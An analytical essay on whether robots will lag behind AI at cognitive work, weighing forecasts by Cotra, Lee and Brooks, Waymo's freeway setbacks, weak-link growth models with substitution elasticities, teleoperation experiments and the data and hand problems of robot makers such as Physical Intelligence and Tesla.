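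Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could take over many of these leftover tasks at once. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at about the same time, from broad training. This is plausible for much of what Lee describes. Carrying a box of parts is a leftover task only because the machine beside it has no legs or wheels, and a mobile robot with mediocre hands could do it. Crawling under houses is harder. Language models also became useful while they still made frequent mistakes, because the user could read the answer and try again, whereas a robot that makes a mistake with a gas pipe may not get a second try.

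Much industrial knowledge has never been written down, so AI can't learn it by reading. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

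Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so it would be profitable to train AI on the job, where it would learn what the technicians know. She adds that more capable AI could do an unfamiliar task badly at first and improve by trial and error. In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that once AI has taken over AI research, it will learn skills such as mining and chipmaking from a tiny fraction of the data that current systems need.

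Lee doubts that automating a chip plant would be so profitable, because the plant might run no faster without its staff. He suggests that the real obstacle to building more plants, especially in America, may be the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise. If so, AI that had learned this expertise would be extremely valuable. Lee's thought experiment, in which every expert disappears overnight, is a fair test of whether AI could survive without people, but during a lag the experts are still at work and can demonstrate what they do. Learning by trial and error in a chip plant would be slower than learning to write software, because it uses up materials and machine time, but it is hard to see why it would take decades while there are still experts to ask.

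### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Both sceptics rely heavily on examples of robots that seemed ready years ago. About six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from widespread.

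Lee suspects that food delivery robots needed too much maintenance for a business with thin margins, and he doesn't think they were waiting for a hardware breakthrough. Brooks adds that every delivery involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over when something goes wrong. That count is a little unfair, since the first two would also handle the food if a human courier brought it. But the robot saves only the courier's pay for a short trip, and some of that goes on operators and repairs. The problem seems to be more a weak business than a slow technology, so we can learn little from it about a robot that could do most manual jobs.

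Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a much bigger market and far more money. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and a 2012 ride on a Californian freeway in a Google prototype. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides only in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

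Waymo has not mastered freeway driving yet. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November and that the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that 11 cars had entered closed lanes since the start of October. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed where its cars could drive to avoid closures.

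Slow regulatory approval explains little of this. California had allowed Waymo's cars on its freeways and withdrew permission only after the fixes failed. It still let them drive on city streets, where Waymo gives "over half a million trips each week", according to a company statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in states that had not ordered it to. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites Waymo's calculation that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. One could argue from this that California was too strict, but a low average does not remove the danger to road crews when a car drives through the cones.

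Demand doesn't seem to be the problem either. Brooks puts the licensed fleet at about 4,000 cars, or some 18 rides per car per day. Costs may be the problem. Brooks describes remote staff who advise cars in situations the software can't resolve, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests for human help that a backlog built up and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Brooks expects the number of human interventions to decide whether driverless taxis make money.

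Both the freeway incidents and the need for helpers stem from the technology. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, blames Waymo's move to AI that learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Such a system can misjudge details such as the gap between two cones, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, and at freeway speed a remote operator may respond too late.

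Waymo's experience supports Lee's view of how long reliability takes, but it isn't evidence about robot hands or mechanical wear, because cars already worked well mechanically before anyone tried to automate them. Cotra thinks that driverless cars lacked mental ability for most of those years and that humanoids lack it now. If she is right, much of the delay could disappear once AI matches people at cognitive work. Brooks would reply that a humanoid is harder to control because it has about 80 joints, while a car has three main controls.

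### How far to trust the history

Brooks draws a general rule from cases like Waymo's. A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, then another 20 years or more to be widely adopted, even in software, and it takes over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had believed that about every earlier technology. His warning is fair, but all of his examples come from a time when people did the engineering, and the periods may be different when AI does most of it.

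Brooks's own records include an exception. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth of 38 percent a year that he says he did not foresee. If humanoid shipments grew that fast from the 62,500 expected from China in 2026, they would pass 60 million a year in about 22 years, or in ten if they doubled every year. Lee accepts that such trends are fairly predictable once they begin, but doubts that today's humanoids are good enough to have started one.

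Brooks's forecasts have been much better than the car industry's. He collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017, and none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true. But he has sometimes been too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no American city would have driverless taxis that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco, though with remote human help. In January 2026 he wrote that the humanoids that companies were promoting had not demonstrated any practical work, but humanoids have since loaded tens of thousands of parts in the Chinese bearing workshop.

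Brooks is also less pessimistic about hands than his language suggests. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to step into people's manual jobs "any time within decades", but he hopes for dexterous hands by 2040. If AI matches people at cognitive work by about 2030, dexterous hands in 2040 would fit a lag of 10 to 15 years better than one of 30.

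## The case that physical work will limit growth

Some economists who expect AI to become extremely capable still expect growth to speed up only gradually. They argue that the necessary work that is hardest to improve limits how fast an economy can grow. If AI designs houses at almost no cost but people still have to lay the pipes, the number of finished houses depends on how much work plumbers can do.

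### From concerts to weak links

The economist William Baumol made the classic version of this argument in 1967, when he observed that countries spend a growing share of their income on things whose makers hardly become more productive, such as live entertainment. A symphony needs as many players as it did a century ago, while a car takes far less labour to build, so concert tickets become expensive compared with cars. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the general rule that if production needs two inputs that replace each other poorly, growth slows towards the rate of the slower-growing input, whose suppliers end up with nearly all the income.

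Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. They found that AI could in principle cause explosive growth by replacing people in research, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit that growth, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026).

Charles Jones of Stanford University has since developed the argument further in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which emphasises "weak links", tasks that limit total output because more of other things cannot easily replace them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the standard example: better engines would not have saved the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle.

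Jones's main example is computers. A desktop machine has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Deciding that is cognitive work, so AI that matched people at cognitive work would remove this weak link. While robots lagged behind AI, the remaining weak links would be physical jobs such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient at night.

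Jones also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. This steady growth fits the weak-link view, because each of those inventions left many essential tasks to people. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) called 2 percent growth the worst case and expected AI to change the economy profoundly within about 25 years.

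### How high the ceiling is

A short formula shows how physical work could limit growth. Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work, and suppose that output is 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P). If C and P are both 1 today, output is also 1. If AI then increases cognitive work tenfold while physical work stays the same, output rises to 1.82. With a hundred times as much cognitive work, output reaches 1.98, and it approaches 2 as cognitive work grows without limit. The first tenfold increase brings more than four-fifths of the possible gain, so further increases in cognitive work add little.

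The two 0.5s are weights that show how much of today's spending on work goes to each kind. If the weight on physical work is 0.3 instead, the ceiling rises from 2 to 3.3. A weight of 0.3 is roughly right for the United States, where mostly manual jobs earn between 25 and 32 percent of all pay, although other jobs involve some physical work too. Physical work has a larger weight in poorer countries, so their ceiling would be lower.

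The formula also assumes that cognitive and physical work are poor substitutes for each other. It uses an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, of 0.5. This means that if physical work becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to cognitive work, companies reduce the ratio of physical to cognitive work by only about 5 percent.

If the elasticity is one, output has no ceiling. With equal weights, output is the square root of C × P. A hundredfold increase in cognitive work then raises output tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it a hundredfold, even if physical work stays constant. If the elasticity is below one, output can reach at most (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's level, where w is the weight on physical work and σ is the elasticity. The table lists values of this ceiling.

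| Elasticity | Ceiling if physical weight is 0.5 | Ceiling if physical weight is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 512 | About 51,000 |
| 1 | None | None |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the same calculation for the American economy. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. If AI supplied unlimited cognitive work, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level at 0.75. These ceilings are low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, including machines, buildings and manual labour. That is reasonable for a year or two, but over a ten-year lag companies would build more machines and buildings.

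Useful physical work could also increase without robots if AI invented better tools or showed people how to work faster. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold, which would lift the ceiling in the half-and-half economy from 2 to 20.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, the average that Gechert and colleagues found in a 2022 review of earlier estimates. Two other recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and at 0.5 to 0.7. All of these figures describe how easily machinery and other capital replace labour, not how easily cognitive work replaces physical work.

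Jones and Tonetti argue that the true elasticity of substitution for individual tasks is probably lower still. When wages rise, companies buy machines to take over some of their workers' tasks, which makes capital and labour look fairly interchangeable even if every task remains necessary. Trammell and Korinek agree that most estimates are well below one, but warn that the elasticity may change over time or depend on which input is scarce.

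Businesses' income from computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of output in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computers have become far more powerful and common. When an input becomes plentiful, its share of income falls if the elasticity is below one, because its price falls faster than its quantity grows, and rises if the elasticity is above one. However, the share also rises when computers take over new tasks, which may explain the increase in the 1990s. The later fall is therefore good evidence that computers are poor substitutes for other inputs in the tasks they already do, but weaker evidence about AI that can do new tasks.

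Some cognitive work can replace physical work. Better route planning can save a lorry journey, and a better design can let builders bolt together a wall they would otherwise have to plaster. Consumers can also choose a film over a haircut. But planning can't replace the work of lifting a patient out of bed. Companies also need time to redesign products and buildings, so substitution is probably easier over 30 years than over three. An elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 seems reasonable for a short lag, but could well be too low for a long one.

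### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much of America's past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. They combined these figures with official productivity data and calculated that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same tasks.

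They then imagine that businesses had kept buying better machines after 1950 but used them only for tasks that machines already did. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If that is right, growth comes mainly from giving machines new tasks, and a long lag in robotics would resemble this imagined economy. AI would keep getting better at cognitive work, but each improvement would add less than the one before.

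Measuring tasks is the weakest part of this work, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call it "heroic". If businesses actually automated tasks at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, too small to support the 87 percent figure.

Jones and Tonetti base their projections on this history. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that they do not rule out explosive growth. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of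 at least 30 percent by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

Most of that difference comes from the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the boost to growth depends on the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, and with capital's share of income steady, automating 1.7 percent of those tasks a year adds about 2.4 percentage points to growth. Automating 20 percent a year would add nearly 30 points. Davidson and several co-authors reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. Their model, as Bazzichi and colleagues describe it, allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

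Jones and Tonetti's two projections do not separate cognitive tasks from physical ones, so neither describes what would happen if robots lagged behind AI. In that case, machines would take over many tasks within a few years and then very few until robots improved. Growth would surge and then fade, and might surge again.

### A model based on computing power

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara of ESADE Business School in Barcelona tries to estimate how long people might still be needed for physical work. Bara starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any task if it has enough computing power. Bara then adds Moravec's paradox by assuming that replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ calculations, ten million times the 10¹⁴ needed to replace an hour of cognitive work.

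Bara's workers supply 10⁹ hours a year, so computers need to do 10²³ calculations a year to take over cognitive work and 10³⁰ to take over physical work. Computing capacity starts at 10²² calculations a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. The tenfold increase needed for cognitive work takes 11.5 years, which is 2.3 (the natural log of 10) divided by 0.2. The 100-million-fold increase needed for physical work takes 92 years. The gap of about 80 years follows entirely from the slow growth in computing power and the fact that physical work requires ten million times as many calculations as cognitive work.

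That growth rate looks much too low. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the complexity of leading AI models roughly quadrupled every year in the decade before their 2023 review. The world's total computing power may not have grown as fast, but even annual doubling would make Bara's waits much shorter.

| Growth in computing power | Years until cognitive work is automatable | Years until physical work is automatable |
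|---|---|---|
| 22 percent a year (Bara's 20 percent, compounded) | 11.5 | 92 |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 | 27 |
| Quadrupling every year | 1.7 | 13 |

Bara also mistakenly enters its starting figure of 10²² as calculations per year, when it is an estimate of how many the world's AI computers can do per second. Correcting this cuts the wait for physical work from 92 years to about six, even at Bara's growth rate. But 10⁹ hours is the work of only about 500,000 people. With enough hours for America's 57 million manual jobs, the corrected wait is about 29 years, or between eight and nine if computing power doubles every year.

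The corrected figures also imply that the world had more than enough computing power for all of America's cognitive work in 2025. AI was not doing all that work, so it must have lacked something other than computing power. Robots also need hands, motors and training data. Bara's model leaves out all three, so it is not a useful forecast of the lag.

Bara's example also doesn't support slow growth, because it uses an elasticity of one. Once AI had taken over cognitive work, output would grow by 10 percent a year, half the growth rate of computing power, even if people still did all the physical work. Bara is mainly concerned with how income is divided. Workers would keep half of all income for as long as they were needed for physical work.

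### If one task in 20 still needs people

In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder points out that if one task in 20 still needed people, those who used to do the other 19 could switch to it. Output could then grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers.

The sum works even if no task can substitute for another, and it shows that the calculations of the ceiling omit the work that replaced workers could do elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can never do 5 percent of tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited automation of the rest raises output only 3.6-fold. If people did all the tasks at first and then all moved into the remaining 5 percent, Jones and Tonetti's formula for labour productivity would give a 72-fold increase.

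Binder's example is much less reassuring if robots lag behind AI, because people would still do far more than one task in 20. About a third of American jobs are mostly manual, so moving everyone else into them could at most triple the number of manual workers. If output doubled every year, it would triple in about 19 months, and the economy would then run short of people again. Many accountants would also need time to learn to wire a house, even with AI guiding them, and some would retire instead.

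In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder describes another way around weak links. Investors could set up a group of factories run entirely by robots, supply it with goods from the rest of the economy, and reinvest everything it makes. The group would grow at the maximum rate until it was larger than the rest of the economy. Jobs elsewhere that still needed people, such as kindergarten teaching, would not slow it down, because factories can run without kindergartens.

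This is a good answer to anyone who expects the need for human carers or teachers to stop industry from growing, but it does not apply if the factories themselves depend on tasks that robots cannot do. If robots could not reline a furnace or repair a power cable, the factories would need more people each time they doubled in size. Industrial growth during a lag therefore depends on how much human work remains in the chain from mines to robot factories, which could be very different from the share of human work in the whole economy.

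### GDP and physical output

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the two sides' disagreement largely to weak links, but some of it comes from defining growth differently. Binder's growth rates describe physical output, while economists usually mean growth in GDP, which values each product at its price. As a product becomes plentiful and cheap, making more of it adds less to GDP.

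Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services they want from other people, such as nursing. Robots then double the output of goods every year for five years, to 32 times the original amount, while the output of services stays the same. At the original prices, total output has risen 16.5-fold. But goods have become very cheap compared with services. If the elasticity between them is 0.5, the earlier formula puts output at 1/(0.5/32 + 0.5), or 1.94, times its original level. Statisticians who regularly update prices, as America's do, would report that GDP had nearly doubled, growing about 14 percent a year. Services would take up 97 percent of all spending, much as Baumol would have predicted.

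Binder and Jones could both be right about such an economy, because an army that wanted drones would care more about the 32-fold increase, and a family paying for a nursing home would care more about the services.

Jones and Tonetti still disagree with Binder about when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their projections on how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past, while Binder calculates what would happen once machines had taken over all of them. Until robots catch up, Jones and Tonetti's approach is the better guide to GDP. Cheap cognitive work would bring a large one-time gain, and its effect on annual growth would depend on the length of the lag. If output doubled, the gain would add about 7 percent a year to growth if spread over ten years, but only 2.3 percent if spread over 30.

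## Are robots held back by their minds or their bodies?

Binder thinks robots lack only intelligence, while Brooks and Lee think robots' hands and joints are also far from ready. If poor software limits robots, better AI will shorten the lag by itself. If hands, gears and sensors are the limit, AI can shorten the lag only by helping engineers improve them, and someone will still have to build and test each new part.

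### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, helps to show whether the robot's software or its body is the problem. A skilled person steers the robot through a job that its software gets wrong. If the person succeeds, the body is good enough for that job and the software is at fault. If the person also fails, the body is probably at fault.

*Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) tested a wheeled, two-armed robot on opening a bin, dropping in a paper cup and closing the lid. People wearing virtual-reality headsets steered the robot through 100 recorded runs. Software trained on those recordings then completed the task in only 13 of 30 attempts. In 15 of the 17 failures, the robot could not press the lid's button, which was small and nearly the same colour as its gripper. The same gripper had pressed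 the button when a person controlled it, so the fault lay in the software's aim.

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had people do ten household tasks 40 times each, both with their own hands and through robot arms. The robot used a two-fingered gripper for four of the tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. The table shows the average times for five tasks and the success rate across all ten. With the assisted controls, operators could feel the robot meeting resistance, and software nudged them away from movements that looked likely to fail.

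| Task | By hand | VR headset | Assisted controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pen from a holder and uncap it | 7 s | 52 s | 31 s |
| Pour water between cups | 12 s | 104 s | 78 s |
| Scoop rice into a cup | 11 s | 74 s | 41 s |
| Fold a towel | 22 s | 234 s | 157 s |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s | 328 s | 174 s |
| Success rate, all ten tasks | 99% | 77% | 98.5% |

Better controls removed nearly all the failures without any change to the robot's arms or hands, so its body was good enough to do these tasks. But even with the assisted controls, the robot was slow, taking roughly four to nine times as long on the ten tasks as a person working by hand.

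Other experiments found smaller slowdowns. In *TeleDex*, Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026) gave seven beginners two minutes to practice steering a robot hand with a phone strapped to their own hand. The beginners then took 74 seconds to move three objects across a table and back, compared with 23 seconds by hand. In *Towards Human-level Intelligence*, an expert operator took only 28 percent longer than a person working by hand to move nine items on a table, and 41 percent longer to sort four items into drawers. Robot arms can therefore move nearly as fast as human arms when the job is simple, and the large slowdowns come with finer work.

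Some of that slowness comes from the connection between person and robot. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people guided the kind of instrument surgeons use inside the eye. By the fourth attempt, they typically took 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by teleoperation. The teleoperated instrument followed a shorter path, but operators broke the task into 58 small movements, compared with about 17 by hand. The time gap shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt, so operators seem to have been slow partly because they were still learning the controls.

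A poor link between the operator and the robot can make a capable body fail the test. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a robot, giving each the same amount of time. People who guided the robot's arm directly completed 481 demonstrations, those using the phone system completed 151, and those using a camera that tracked their hands completed 28. Nobody using the camera succeeded at typing on a keyboard or wiping a whiteboard. People guiding the arm directly succeeded at typing 71 percent of the time, so an engineer who had tried only the camera might have wrongly concluded that the robot could not type.

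In a small pilot for *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026), operators struggled with a box, a mixer and a waffle iron. The controls did not always copy their finger positions, and gave them no direct way to press harder with a particular finger.

If a person can do a job by steering a robot, that is good evidence that the robot's body is capable of it, but a person's failure is weak evidence that it isn't. AI might do better than a human operator because it can run close to the robot and read the force in each motor directly. In *FingerViP* (2026), people steering a robot hand succeeded 96.5 percent of the time at four awkward tasks, such as fetching an object from behind a curtain. Some of the failures came from network trouble and unreliable tracking of the operator's hand.

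These experiments mostly involve light objects. The robot arms used by Zhou and colleagues can carry at most 3.5 kilograms. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) did include hammering, and people did better at it using a setup attached to the robot hand than controlling the hand remotely. More importantly, 40 successful attempts do not show whether a hand would survive 40,000 attempts.

### Remote manipulators and hooks

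People were doing skilled work through machines long before these experiments. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that others later built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. If a person can do such work through a machine, an AI with the same skill could too.

Companies have mostly used remote manipulators where a person could not go. They had little reason to use them elsewhere, because an employer who still has to pay the operator saves nothing by putting a robot between that person and the work. Their limited use is therefore little evidence that the machines are slow or expensive. The history shows that robot bodies can do skilled work, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do it at a competitive cost.

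Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. Robot hands are already better than these hooks, so Binder infers that a capable mind could do a lot with simple hands.

This is good evidence that manual work doesn't require a copy of the human hand, but weaker evidence that hands hardly matter. Someone with a hook feels some of its resistance through the cable and shoulder harness, and many users have a second, intact hand to steady the work. The example also leaves out how fast people work with a hook. A farmer may still be glad to mend a fence if it takes twice as long, but the delay would matter in a factory.

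Binder also suggests redesigning the work. A robot does not need fingers to pull a drill's trigger if engineers mount the drill on its arm. That should work well in a new factory but would help less in an old house, where the pipes, screws and switches are already in place and were made for human hands.

### How robots learn to move

Most leading robot models are trained in three steps. Engineers start with a model already trained on images and text. For example, the American start-up Physical Intelligence based π0.7, introduced in April 2026, on Google's Gemma 3, a language model with four billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A model like Gemma 3 can recognise an oven mitt and understand "open the drawer", but it has not been trained to move anything.

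Next, the model learns by imitation. People teleoperate robots through thousands of tasks while computers record the camera images, joint positions and operators' commands. Training then adjusts the model until it can predict the commands from the images and a written instruction. The bin-opening robot's software, for instance, was trained to remove random noise that engineers had added to recorded movements. To control the robot, it refines pure noise into a short sequence of movements that suits what the cameras show, 20 times a second. π0.7 has a separate part with 860 million parameters for generating movements.

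A robot that only imitates people will copy their hesitations, and it may be unable to recover from a mistake that no operator made. The third step, reinforcement learning, lets the robot practise and strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. Physical Intelligence used it to train separate models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. A later model, π0.7, learned from recordings of their practice and does all three jobs about as reliably as they do, and sometimes faster, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026).

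The recordings also include clumsy attempts, which would normally teach a robot bad habits. Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed and quality, so the model can learn from poor attempts without copying them. When the robot goes to work, its instructions specify fast, high-quality work.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The best recent evidence that robot software can handle something new is a test in which Physical Intelligence told its model π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had not collected demonstrations of cooking with one. After a long search of the training data, its researchers found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another laboratory. π0.7 made a few false starts and completed part of the job, and it did much better when a person talked it through each step. In an early version of the experiment, half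 an hour of rewording the instructions raised the success rate from 5 to 95 percent, a researcher said in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*.

Physical Intelligence also ran something close to a teleoperation test. It had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the model's recordings of folding came from a much smaller robot. The operators who had made those recordings, who averaged 375 hours' experience, also tried the task with the heavy arms for the first time. The software and the people succeeded equally often. Software is evidently no longer far behind people at this job, though the operators would probably have improved with practice.

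Both results come from the company that sells the model. An older model, π0.5, did much worse in an outside test. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that it succeeded in only 24 percent of attempts at simulated tasks it had not trained on. Even on tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 100 percent for taking meat off a grill to zero for fitting an object onto a square peg. Nothing wears out or slips out of alignment in a simulator, so the software must have caused most of these failures.

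Robots do better at a single job in one place. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that with the intermediate model, π0.6, a robot at a laundry worked without help 92 percent of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. The packing company still employs people to step in remotely when its robots get stuck.

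Customers also still have to teach the robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a service that lets businesses train the company's latest models further on recordings of their own task. This is far less work than programming a robot arm by hand, but hiring a new warehouse worker doesn't require it.

### What general AI models can add

General AI models, which were not built for robots, already contain a lot of knowledge about the physical world. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) introduced a model made for robots, which averaged 72.5 across 28 sets of tests of physical understanding. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, did about as well. Binder adds that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs.

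The air fryer shows how such knowledge could help. After people had coached the robot several times, Physical Intelligence trained a second model on their instructions. This model then generated the instruction for each step, so the robot could use the air fryer without human help. A general AI that had read the manual could plausibly give those instructions from the start. Better general AI should therefore help most when a robot can already make every movement a job requires but can't work out which to make next.

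Better AI helps less with movement. Robots learn to move from recordings and practice, so better AI shortens the lag on its own only if it can also learn movement from less data.

### The shortage of data

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. One person would need roughly that long, or about 876 million hours, to read all the text that trains a large language model. By September 2026 Tesla had collected more than 500,000 hours of training data for its humanoid, Optimus, according to Clubic's *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus*. By Goldberg's measure, language models have about 1,750 times as much.

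Much of Tesla's data is recordings of people, which may be why the earlier estimate for the whole world was also only about 500,000 usable hours. Collections of robot movement are smaller. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world movements.

Goldberg's comparison illustrates the shortage of robot data, but it is a poor guide to how much robots need. An hour of video and joint movements contains different information from an hour of reading, and robot models start with what they have learned from text. A five-year-old who can get dressed and pour a drink has been awake for only about 20,000 hours. Children inherit a great deal from evolution, but their example suggests that robots could manage with far less than 876 million hours if they learned more efficiently.

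Besides missing physical details, simulators are biased towards situations their designers have prepared for, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). They are most useful after engineers have adjusted them to match extensive real-world measurements.

Recordings of people look more promising. In *TouchBridge* (2026), a successful demonstration took 82 seconds to collect by teleoperation and about 12 seconds when a person did the task directly. Robots trained on 60 human demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for robots trained on the same number of teleoperated ones. The method also uses information about touch, so it partly answers Brooks's objection to learning from ordinary video. At least for the tasks tested, collecting data about seven times as fast seems worth the loss of five percentage points.

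Tesla has trained its Optimus robot on a large number of recordings of people. It first put motion-capture suits on its factory workers, some of whom complained that they were training their replacements. It then gave the job to dedicated teams, who wear helmets with cameras at centres in Colorado, Arizona and Florida. Clubic reports that Optimus still needs several days to learn a basic task, so half a million hours of recordings have evidently not been enough, at least with Tesla's methods.

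Robots can also gather data themselves. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise many tasks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Elon Musk, its chief executive, explained that Tesla has millions of cars sending back driving data but no such fleet of robots. If each robot practised for 4,000 hours a year, the academy would produce 40 to 80 million hours of data annually. A general-purpose model may need tens of millions of hours, which the academy would gather in about a year, but matching Goldberg's figure would take 11 to 22 years.

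That assumes the robots last. Musk has said that one problem still to solve is making sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. If 20,000 robots each ran nonstop for a month and then failed, they would produce fewer than 15 million hours of data in total. Faulty touch sensors would also spoil the data. An unreliable body can therefore hold back a robot's mind, because robots learn by using their hands.

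### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla's difficulty with robot hands is informative because the company has plenty of money, long experience of mass production and a design that closely imitates the human hand. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, on a call with investors in October 2026, a Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts to get right and the robot's custom gears might not be reliable enough. Musk agreed that the hand was the main difficulty. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use.

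The hands are also hard to make. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September that Tesla was struggling to build the robots reliably. Each hand and forearm contains more than 100 screws and other small parts, according to Clubic. Machines on the assembly line sometimes misalign them, so workers have to fix many of the robots afterwards. The touch sensors are unreliable too. Tesla plans to move them next year into a removable "sensing glove", so that a faulty sensor no longer means replacing the whole hand, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*.

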